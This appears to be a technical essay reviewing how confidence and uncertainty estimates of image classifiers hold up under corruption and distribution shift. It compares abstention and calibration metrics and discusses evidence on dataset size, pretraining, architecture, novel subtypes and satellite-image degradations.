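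The highest possible AUAC at a given accuracy a is the area under the perfect curve. The flat part has an area of a, and the rest is the integral of a/c from a to 1, which is −a ln a, so the total is a − a ln a. Since a random ranking has an AUAC of a, an uncertainty estimate can add at most −a ln a to the base accuracy.

As accuracy falls, this maximum rises and then shrinks towards zero. It is 0.19 at an accuracy of 0.785, where the ImageNet baseline started, peaks at about 0.37 when accuracy is also about 0.37, and is 0.35 at an accuracy of 0.25, near where the classifiers ended. It is small at both extremes because there are few errors to avoid when accuracy is very high and few right answers to find when it is very low.

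The gain from abstention on ImageNet, which Mucsányi and colleagues took as a good sign for the estimates, therefore grows partly because accuracy falls. In the model above, where the ranking doesn't change, AUAC minus accuracy also rises, from 0.14 at 80% accuracy to 0.24 at 25%. As a share of the maximum possible gain at each accuracy, it falls from 78% to 69%. The gain can grow whether the ranking improves, stays the same or gets somewhat worse.

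### Why AURC and E-AURC can tell a different story

Many papers report abstention results as error rates instead of accuracies. AURC is the area under the curve of error rate on answered inputs against coverage, so it equals 1 − AUAC, and lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed it in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), together with E-AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions. They illustrate the curve with a network that has a 29% error rate on CIFAR-100. Rejecting the half of the images with the lowest confidence cuts the error rate on the rest to about 6%, whereas a perfect ranking would cut it to zero.

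Geifman and colleagues intended the subtraction to allow comparisons across different problems, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues show this with two classifiers, one 20% accurate and the other 80% accurate. Each gives every image the same confidence, so neither can rank them, and both have an AUROC of 0.5. But their E-AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, which makes the more accurate classifier's confidences look better.

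The perfect-ranking bound explains the difference. E-AURC is the distance from the actual AUAC up to the perfect one, and the abstention gain is the distance from the base accuracy up to the actual AUAC. Together they cover the whole range:

abstention gain + E-AURC = −a ln a

When accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.25, the range widens from 0.18 to 0.35, and both parts can grow at once, as they do in the model with a constant AUROC.

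| | a = 0.8 | a = 0.25 | Apparent change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| AUAC | 0.94 | 0.49 | much worse |
| AUAC − accuracy | 0.14 | 0.24 | better |
| E-AURC | 0.04 | 0.11 | worse |
| AUGRC | 0.044 | 0.309 | much worse |

Depending on the metric, the same experiment could show that corruption improved the uncertainty estimates, damaged them or left them unchanged. Under distribution shift, Rabanser and Papernot measure a gap whose total area is E-AURC, so a wider gap doesn't by itself contradict a constant AUROC. Comparing such results requires recomputing them with the same metric.

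AURC also gives a lot of weight to the most confident errors. A wrong prediction at the top of the ranking counts in the error rate at every coverage level, including the lowest, where it may be one of only two or three predictions. Among 10,000 images, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one method below another that had lower accuracy and a worse AUROC, because of a few very confident errors among the first method's 446 mistakes. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the classifier was arguably not at fault. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of their six datasets.

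They regard the heavy weighting as a flaw, but *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) makes it seem more reasonable by interpreting AURC as the expected error rate on answered inputs when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A user who might really operate at 1% coverage should care a lot about the top 1% of predictions. Most users would not operate at that coverage, and for them the weighting mostly adds noise.

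Mucsányi and colleagues also evaluated their ImageNet methods with rAULC, which adjusts AUAC for accuracy in a different way from E-AURC, and the two metrics ranked the methods quite differently. E-AURC agreed closely with plain AUAC, while rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC for correctness prediction.

### Why rescaling changes the ranking little or not at all

All the metrics in the table depend only on the order of the confidences and on which predictions are right. If corruption makes the confidences too high, correcting them with a strictly increasing function, such as squaring, keeps their order and leaves every metric unchanged. Any change in which predictions pass the threshold could also be made by moving the threshold. Such a correction can still be valuable, because it can replace a misleading 0.95 with an accurate 0.61, but it can't fix cases where the original scores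 ranked a wrong prediction at or above a right one.

Temperature scaling is not quite a correction of this kind, because it rescales the logits and not the confidence itself. With a temperature T, the confidence is

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap/T))

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one, and each gap is the predicted class's logit minus that class's logit. With two classes there is only one gap. A larger gap then means a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order can't change.

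With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two images ranks higher by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the first image has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first image ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Raising the temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which lowers the first image's confidence more because both of its other classes are fairly close to the predicted one, while the second image has one very close class and one distant one.

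Researchers disagree about how often temperature scaling changes the ranking in practice. Rabanser and Papernot consider swaps rare because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This probably understates the effect, since a pair swaps whenever one of those temperatures lies between the old setting and the new one, and a large change can therefore swap many pairs. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC on ImageNet, but mostly for networks whose fitted temperature was below 1. Networks with a temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, tended to get worse. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the ranking for some networks, but it isn't a reliable way to repair a poor one.

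A larger change requires a different scaling factor for each image. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size. The paper reports that a simple correction after training can reduce a normalised version of AURC by up to 62%, using at most one labelled example per class. The methods that helped on ordinary test images also helped under distribution shift. A reduction that large suggests that some networks contain much better information about their errors than their softmax confidence shows.

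### Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on what the user has already decided.

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can the estimate still tell right predictions from wrong ones? | AUROC |
| The threshold is fixed. How often will an answer be wrong? | Error rate on answered inputs, with coverage |
| Answers must be 95% accurate. How many images can the system answer? | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
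| Reviewers can check 30% of images. How accurate are the other answers? | Accuracy at 70% coverage |
| The threshold is undecided. How many errors will get through, per image received? | AUGRC |
| Can a user read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right? | ECE |

The table omits E-AURC because none of these questions can be answered directly with it. It is still useful for comparing uncertainty estimates for the same classifier, since they share the same perfect-ranking bound.

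No single metric can replace the others. Galil and colleagues compare two programs that predict share prices. Program A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Program B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A scores better on AURC, ECE and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18 on the last). But an investor who can decline to trade should choose B if avoiding losses matters most, because B's confident predictions are never wrong. B scores better on AUROC and on coverage at a required accuracy of, say, 99%. A weather forecaster who has to make a prediction every day gains nothing from being able to abstain, so calibration matters more.

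Some recent studies report the measures side by side. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, reports AUROC, AURC, calibration and error rates at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Readers can pick the figure that fits their use.

Researchers normally compute all of these measures with every mistake weighted equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have identical AURC and E-AURC even though one makes its serious errors with high confidence and the other makes only minor errors with high confidence. The same proof covers any metric that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC. A skin clinic that fears missed melanomas more than needless biopsies has to build that difference into the metric. The generalised risk of Traub and colleagues can do this by adding up the severity of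 the errors on the cases a system answers, instead of counting them.

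## Is the amount of training data the cause?

Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the difference between their two experiments to dataset size. They write that the lack of robustness on CIFAR-10 "gets resolved by scaling to a larger dataset", though elsewhere they call this only a possibility. If they are right, the problem should shrink as developers train on more images. But ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in too many other ways for these two experiments to show that dataset size is the cause. In the closest thing to a controlled test, more pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration on clean images.

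### What else differed between the two experiments

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes, so a network gets about 1,280 images of each class from ImageNet and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. If robustness depended on the number of examples per class, CIFAR-10 should have produced the more robust estimates. ImageNet's advantage is in variety, so "more data" is an ambiguous explanation.

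The networks were also trained differently. The pretrained ImageNet network came from the checkpoint resnet50.a1_in1k in timm, a public software library, and its first training run had its own augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Most CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch with only random crops and flips. Such choices can change a ranking even when the data stay the same. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, CutMix made confidence a worse guide to when to abstain.

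Resolution may also matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while ImageNet networks usually take 224 by 224 crops, which have about 50,000. Blur that leaves a dog's outline visible in a large photograph could remove most of the useful detail from a tiny one.

The number of classes limits how uncertain a network's predictions can be. Their entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of that number, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Given a foggy photo of a dog, an ImageNet network can spread its probability over dozens of similar breeds, so its confidence can drop a lot. A CIFAR-10 network has only a few plausible alternatives, perhaps just "cat", and may more easily give a wrong answer with high confidence. This mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

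Finally, the two tests started from different levels. The baseline network is wrong on 21.5% of clean ImageNet photographs, many of them ambiguous, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 is very high and the best methods have an AUROC of 0.95. A drop to 0.85 under corruption would be large, but it would only bring the CIFAR-10 AUROC down to the median that Galil and colleagues measured on clean ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet curve may be flat partly because ranking was already difficult before any corruption.

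### An experiment that would isolate data size

In an appendix to the benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues trained twelve methods from scratch on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, but they report only the mean uncertainty on clean test images. For deep ensembles, the mean epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.161 with 10% of the data to 0.037 with all of it, and the mean aleatoric uncertainty fell from 0.235 to 0.084. (In theory, more data shouldn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so this is another sign that the methods don't separate the two.) The networks became more certain on average, but these averages don't show whether they were more certain when they were right, or what effect corruption would have had.

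A proper test would be to train one network design from scratch on random subsets of ImageNet, keeping the classes, resolution, augmentation and number of training steps the same. A 4% subset would have roughly 50 images per class, and about as many in total as CIFAR-10. Researchers would then run every network on ImageNet-C. If AUROC fell along with accuracy for the network trained on 4% of the images but stayed flat for the one trained on all of them, the amount of data would be a cause.

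Separating the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety would require a second set of runs. Researchers could label every picture with one of ten broad categories, such as "dog" or "vehicle", to keep the task the same. Each run would use 12,800 pictures, drawn from 10, 100 or all 1,000 of the original classes. Shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels would test whether resolution matters.

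Even in this design, the network trained on 4% of the data is trained on each picture 25 times as often, because the number of steps is the same, and this encourages memorisation and overconfidence. Matching the number of epochs instead would give it far less training. In either case, it would also be less accurate on clean images. A convincing study would probably need both versions, and would have to compare networks with similar accuracies.

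The nearest published experiment is in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google. They used BiT, a family of large ResNets pretrained on a big general collection of pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They varied the number of pretraining pictures while holding the number of training steps constant. More pictures had little consistent effect on the ECE. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

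A comparison of whole datasets led to the same conclusion. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively for a small version of the model, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. Accuracy, however, rose consistently with more data.

This is good evidence against a general rule that more data improves calibration, but it doesn't settle the question about ranking. All of these models later trained on the full ImageNet, so none had as little data as a CIFAR-10 network. The test images were clean, and ECE can stay the same while AUROC changes.

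Two more recent studies are relevant but don't answer the question. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) proposes a new way of choosing when to abstain and repeats its tests on shifted images with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The method kept its advantage over others, so large-scale pretraining was not the source of that advantage. But the test compares methods on one network rather than networks trained on different amounts of data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) weakly supports the benchmark's result on small images. On CIFAR-10-C, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below that of a perfect ranking as severity rose, but this gap can widen as accuracy falls even if AUROC stays constant.

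### Calibration under corruption, 2019 to 2021

Calibration has a longer record. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted test sets (16 types of corruption at five severities). The table shows the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across those test sets for three of their methods.

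| ECE on corrupted images | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

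Calibration worsened on both datasets as the perturbations became more severe, so training on more than a million images did not prevent the decline. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty quality consistently degrades along with accuracy, whatever the method. Their ImageNet network was trained from scratch, whereas the 2024 benchmark used a pretrained one.

The upper quartiles are lower on ImageNet, which fits the idea that more training data helps, but the two networks also differed in depth, resolution and number of classes, which could also explain the result. Network size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because calibration under medium and heavy corruption did not improve when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network. The choice of method made a bigger difference than the choice of dataset, since an ensemble on CIFAR-10 had a lower upper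 quartile than a single network on ImageNet.

Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that calibration still declined on ImageNet-C, but more slowly for two newer designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolution, the operation ResNets use to detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image. For some of these models, the ECE rose so little that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

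The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences in calibration between model families. On clean ImageNet photographs, BiT remained worse calibrated than ViT at a given accuracy, whichever of the three datasets it was trained on. Minderer and colleagues therefore speculate that a network's architecture strongly affects its calibration.

### Models whose calibration improves as pictures get worse

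In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) checked whether this trend continued. They tested three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on clean ImageNet photographs and 95 corrupted versions of them (19 corruption types at five severities). They also used two other sets of real photographs: ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

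On clean photographs, the recent models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The recent models were also underconfident, whereas older networks are typically overconfident.

As corruption became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the recent models' ECE fell, although both groups became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy dropped sharply, the recent models' ECE stayed about the same, while the older models' ECE rose substantially.

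Much of this apparent robustness comes from two errors that cancel out. As in the earlier example of mild corruption, the network starts out underconfident, and its accuracy then falls faster than its confidence. Temperature scaling exposes the second error by removing the first. Suppose that a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on clean photographs, and that temperature scaling on clean photographs removes the gap. If fog then lowers accuracy by 0.20 and confidence by 0.11, the network becomes overconfident by 0.09.

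| | Clean | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Mean confidence as trained | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gap | −0.09 | 0 |
| Mean confidence after temperature scaling | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0 | +0.09 |

The network as trained looks perfectly calibrated in fog only because this fog happens to be the right strength. Temperature scaling corrects calibration on clean images but worsens it in fog, even though confidence responds to fog in the same way with or without scaling. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, whose ECE was 0.018 higher at severity 4 and 0.034 higher at severity 5 with temperature scaling than without it.

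Minderer and colleagues had already described the effect in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, whose ECE also improved under corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, its ECE got worse as corruption became more severe, as in every other family. They traced the underconfidence to label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The amount of label smoothing that gave the best ECE varied with severity, but after temperature scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the best ECE at every severity.

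The recent models have still made some progress. Hekler and colleagues found that they moved less towards overconfidence than older models, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. After recalibration on clean photographs, the recent models also had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. Cancellation therefore explains why the ECE went down, but not why the gap between confidence and accuracy moved so little.

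Extra pretraining data was not enough on its own to make a model behave like the three recent ones. Those three were all pretrained on ImageNet-22k, while ResNet and Swin were trained only on the standard ImageNet. But ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is essentially the same collection as ImageNet-22k, and it behaved like the older models. Hekler and colleagues say that architecture, data, augmentation and regularisation could all have contributed, and that separating them would take a large training effort, which they did not attempt.

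Hekler and colleagues' medical experiments suggest that the kind of data matters rather than the amount. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. This time calibration got worse along with accuracy for every model, including the two recent ones. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the medical task also had only seven classes and about 10,000 pictures. Either way, a network that stayed calibrated on web photographs may not stay calibrated after a hospital fine-tunes it on scans.

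### What an estimator learns from millions of varied pictures

All of this evidence concerns calibration. For ranking, the most informative study is *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024), which trained an uncertainty estimator on ImageNet-21k and tested it on datasets that were not used in training. Two of its four authors, Michael Kirchhof and Seong Joon Oh, also worked on the 2024 benchmark.

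Their estimator is a small head attached to a ViT. The main body of the network, the backbone, turns a picture x into a list of numbers e(x), called a representation. The classifier uses this list to choose a class, and the head uses the same list to output one uncertainty score, u. In the earlier version of the method, both learned together by minimising

total loss = classification loss + (u − classification loss)²

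The second term trains the head to predict the classifier's loss on each picture. Training treats that loss as a fixed target in this term, so the network can't reduce the term by changing its classifications. Training on this term can still change the backbone, and the changes that helped the head harmed the classifier. Users of the method had to stop training early, after roughly 12 epochs.

Kirchhof and colleagues removed this conflict by stopping the gradient, the signal used to adjust each part of a network during training, from passing from the head to the backbone. Training the head can therefore no longer reduce the classifier's accuracy. Because the backbone doesn't change, it also has to process the training pictures only once, after which the head can learn from the saved representations. For a large ViT, seven epochs on ImageNet-21k took under two and a half hours on one graphics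 card instead of 18 days.

They also changed the target from a number to an order. For any two pictures, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, 0.1 − (u of the picture with the higher classification loss − u of the other))

If the harder picture scores 0.50 and the easier one 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero when the harder picture scores at least 0.1 higher. The scores can therefore rank pictures, but they aren't probabilities, so calibration doesn't apply to them.

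The new datasets have different classes, so the original classifier can't label them. For each picture, Kirchhof and colleagues instead find the one with the most similar representation and count the match as correct if both show the same class. They then compute an AUROC for how well the uncertainty scores separate correct matches from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.791 on the pretraining dataset, 0.758 on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and 0.739 on CIFAR-10. It was only 0.589 on car models and 0.495, no better than chance, on photographs of house numbers. The uncertainty scores transferred best to datasets that resembled the pretraining pictures.

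More data seemed to help a little. The average AUROC on three unseen datasets was 0.028 ± 0.014 higher with ImageNet-21k than with the standard ImageNet, which has less than a tenth as many images. But the backbone changed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data size either.

Kirchhof and colleagues blurred pictures from the unseen datasets, added noise, covered parts with grey boxes and zoomed in closely. Each change raised the uncertainty scores, and stronger damage raised them further, although zooming was the only change included in the model's training. Yet the scores were distributed almost identically on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and using them to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 0.503, about the same as guessing.

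The estimator therefore detects poor image quality rather than unfamiliar content. A blurred photograph of a familiar dog gets a high uncertainty score, but a sharp photograph of something the network never learned about may not. This is an advantage for its intended use, because an estimator that gave high uncertainty to every picture in a new dataset could not rank them.

Varied training data may be why the uncertainty ranking stayed reliable on ImageNet-C. Noise, blur and fog remove information from a picture, and a network trained on varied photographs can apparently detect this loss even in forms it hasn't seen. Its confidence would then be lowest on the most damaged pictures, where it makes the most errors. A special head may not be necessary, because on most of the datasets the entropy of an ordinary ImageNet-21k classifier ranked pictures about as well as the trained head did. If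 this explanation is right, the ranking should be much less reliable under shifts that leave the picture sharp, such as a new subtype of a known class.

### Are the standard corruptions still unfamiliar?

Large models may do well on ImageNet-C because they have already seen similar pictures in training. Many web images are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer outside the training distribution of models trained on web-scale collections. A high score might therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that it trained on similar images.

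Familiarity with perturbed images can't explain much about accuracy in the 2024 benchmark. Its ImageNet network was trained on far fewer photographs than a web-scale model, and any perturbed images among them were not enough to keep its accuracy from collapsing. The uncertainty estimates might have needed fewer such images, though. A network could learn from a few blurry photographs to assign high uncertainty to others like them, without learning to recognise what they show.

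*LAION-C* offers a way to check, because it contains six new types of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. Li, Klein and colleagues report that these distortions are difficult for current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o. Human volunteers also classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory, and their answers help to show whether the objects are still recognisable. Researchers could measure AUROC and accuracy on these pictures for one network trained only on ImageNet and another trained on web data. If the web-trained network's AUROC held up on ImageNet-C but fell on the new distortions, familiarity with the distortions would be the better explanation. If it held up on both, the case for breadth of training data would be much stronger.

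## Under which natural shifts does confidence fail along with the classifier?

Every corruption in ImageNet-C degrades the photograph. Other natural shifts leave the picture sharp but change what it shows, e.g. when a classifier trained on lions and tigers is shown a jaguar. In a direct comparison from 2026, confidence reacted less to such changes in content than to degraded images. But confidence also failed on satellite images that were visibly degraded by cloud, blur and noise.

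### New variants of known classes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026, *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*) trained networks to recognise broad classes from some of their subtypes and tested them on other subtypes. Their largest dataset, IN-25, has 25 broad classes such as dog, fruit and building. The networks were trained on 383 subtypes and tested on 3,872 new ones. The correct answer was always one of the known classes, so an unfamiliar breed of dog still had to be classified as a dog.

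The test was repeated on two smaller datasets built from ImageNet (Living-17 and Nonliving-26), on CIFAR-100, and on iNat-25, where the broad classes are biological orders and the subtypes are species. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, or a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. The last two columns give the falls, with both scales normalised so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | AUROC, familiar → new subtypes | Normalised fall in accuracy | Normalised fall in AUROC |
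|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 91% → 61% | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Living-17 | 89% → 57% | 0.93 → 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84% → 45% | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85% → 45% | 0.89 → 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| iNat-25 | 76% → 64% | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

On IN-25 and Living-17, AUROC and accuracy fell by about the same amount. On the other three datasets, the estimates stayed reliable slightly longer than the classifier, but no curve was as flat as the one from ImageNet-C. An AUROC of 0.75 is much better than guessing, so abstention would still help, but far less than a test on familiar subtypes would suggest.

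Mean confidence fell much less than accuracy. Across the five network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on every dataset except iNat-25, while confidence fell by 7 to 16. On iNat-25, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. These drops may have been smaller because the training data covered 3,427 species, which made the new species more likely to resemble one already in it.

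To check whether any loss of accuracy would have had this effect, Su and colleagues applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to their test pictures of familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the strength that reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. At these strengths, corruption lowered a ResNet-50's mean confidence by an average of 17.3 points across four datasets, compared with 9.9 points for new subtypes, and the drop was larger under corruption on every dataset.

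This is good evidence that networks react more to damage than to novelty. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because Su and colleagues report no AUROC for the corrupted pictures, and confidence can fall by the same amount on right and wrong predictions. The iNat-25 comparison also uses only three corruptions, since the others reduced accuracy too much even at their mildest.

The new subtypes were also hard to detect. On IN-25, softmax confidence separated new subtypes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Training with only the label "dog" does not require a network to separate breeds in its feature space, so a new breed can land among the familiar ones.

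Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem either. With a temperature fitted to familiar subtypes, the ECE on new ones fell only from 21.7% to 17.8%. A much higher temperature, fitted with the labels of the new subtypes, lowered it to 2–5%. But it raised the ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10%, so a user would have to know which pictures were new before applying it.

### Variety and pretraining

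The damage varied greatly between classes. The IN-25 networks learned "dog" from 117 breeds, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on new breeds was 96%, with an ECE of 2.2%. They learned "big cat" from only three subtypes. Accuracy on new big cats was 5%, down from 96% on the familiar ones, and the ECE was 81%. Across the 25 classes, overconfidence on new subtypes tended to be lower when training included more subtypes (rank correlation −0.82).

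Su and colleagues then varied the number of subtypes per class from one to four while keeping the number of pictures per class fixed. The difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes shrank steadily from 31 to 23 points. This controlled comparison, which the 2024 benchmark lacks, suggests that the difference depends on the variety of the training pictures rather than their number. However, ECE measures calibration, and accuracy on new subtypes also rose from 26% to 46%, which would narrow the difference even if confidence stayed the same.

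Pretraining also helped. On IN-25, Su and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one whose backbone was first trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on new subtypes | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Fall in mean confidence | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, new subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
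| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| AUROC of the Mahalanobis method for detecting new subtypes | 0.45 | 0.75 |

With pretraining, confidence fell further on new subtypes, leaving less overconfidence. But confidence also became less sensitive to corruption, and the difference between the two kinds of shift nearly disappeared. The strong contrast between corruption and new subtypes may therefore be typical of networks trained from scratch on broad labels, which few developers would use today. Su and colleagues don't report the pretrained network's AUROC for correctness prediction, so we don't know whether pretraining also fixed how confidence ranks correct predictions against incorrect ones.

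### Clouds, noise and blur in satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested visible damage outside everyday photographs, comparing 16 backbones on four sets of satellite and aerial images. Eight were pretrained on such images and seven on ordinary photographs, while one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers froze each backbone and trained a linear classifier on its features, using 2,600 to 24,800 clean images per dataset. They then added clouds with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five severities.

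Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Almost every model became overconfident. Mean confidence, estimated roughly by adding average ECE to average accuracy, was about 0.69 at severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5, so it hardly changed while accuracy fell by more than half.

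On clean images, rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to zero as severity rose. For three backbones under heavy sensor noise, rejection slightly lowered accuracy, so rejecting images at random would have been better.

Some of this decay occurs because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. If all the rejected predictions are wrong, accuracy rises from a to a/0.9, a gain of a/9. That is 0.093 at an accuracy of 0.84 but only 0.017 at 0.15, so even a perfect ranking would have added little accuracy by the end.

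E-AURC, the area between the actual abstention curve and a perfect one, is more informative, but it also depends on base accuracy. We can allow for this by comparing the measured values with those expected at the same accuracies from a random ranking and from the earlier model with normally distributed confidence scores and a constant AUROC of 0.85.

| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
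|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| E-AURC, measured | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| E-AURC if AUROC stayed at 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E-AURC of a random ranking | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Lower accuracy alone would have raised E-AURC to about 0.10. The measured value rose to twice that, so the confidence ranking must also have got worse. On clean images, the confidences achieved about three quarters of the improvement a perfect ranking would give over a random one, but at severity 5 they achieved less than a third. These estimates come from averages over backbones and datasets with different accuracies, but averaging can't easily explain such a large difference.

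Motion blur was milder, with accuracy still at 0.47 at severity 5. E-AURC reached 0.148 at that severity, compared with about 0.09 if AUROC had stayed at 0.85. Under sensor noise, E-AURC began to fall again after severity 2, but this is not necessarily a recovery. Lehmann and colleagues point out that accuracy was by then 0.29 or lower, and that a confidence ranking has little left to improve as accuracy approaches chance.

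### Can features that barely move explain it?

On clean images, the backbones pretrained on satellite images performed about as well as those pretrained on ordinary photographs, with average accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under cloud at severity 3, however, the ECE was 0.40 for the satellite group and 0.24 for the photograph group. The satellite group had the higher ECE in all fifteen combinations of corruption and severity.

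Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite backbones' features change too little when the image changes. Pretraining on satellite images may favor features that stay the same under slight changes to the image. If cloud then covers a scene, the features barely change. The linear classifier computes its logits from those features alone, so the logits also barely change and confidence stays high.

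Several measurements fit this account. Lehmann and colleagues compared the features of clean and corrupted images using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. CKA averaged about 0.82 for the satellite group and 0.61 for the other. Confidence also fell less in the satellite group when an image's features moved further. About 14% of the satellite group's test predictions were wrong despite a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose features had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6% in the other group. In all fifteen conditions, backbones with a higher CKA tended to have a larger increase in ECE, although the correlation was statistically significant in only six.

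Yet rigid features can't be the whole explanation. If the features stayed still, the predictions would stay the same and accuracy would not collapse. CKA can stay high even when accuracy falls, because it ignores any movement that all images share. If cloud shifts every image's features in the same direction by the same amount, CKA remains 1, but the shift can carry many images deep into the region of a wrong class, where the classifier is confident.

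Panopticon, a backbone pretrained to accept images from any satellite sensor, is a clear exception. Its features were rigid by this measure, with a CKA of 0.79, but only 3% of its predictions were overconfident errors of the kind described above, the lowest share of any backbone.

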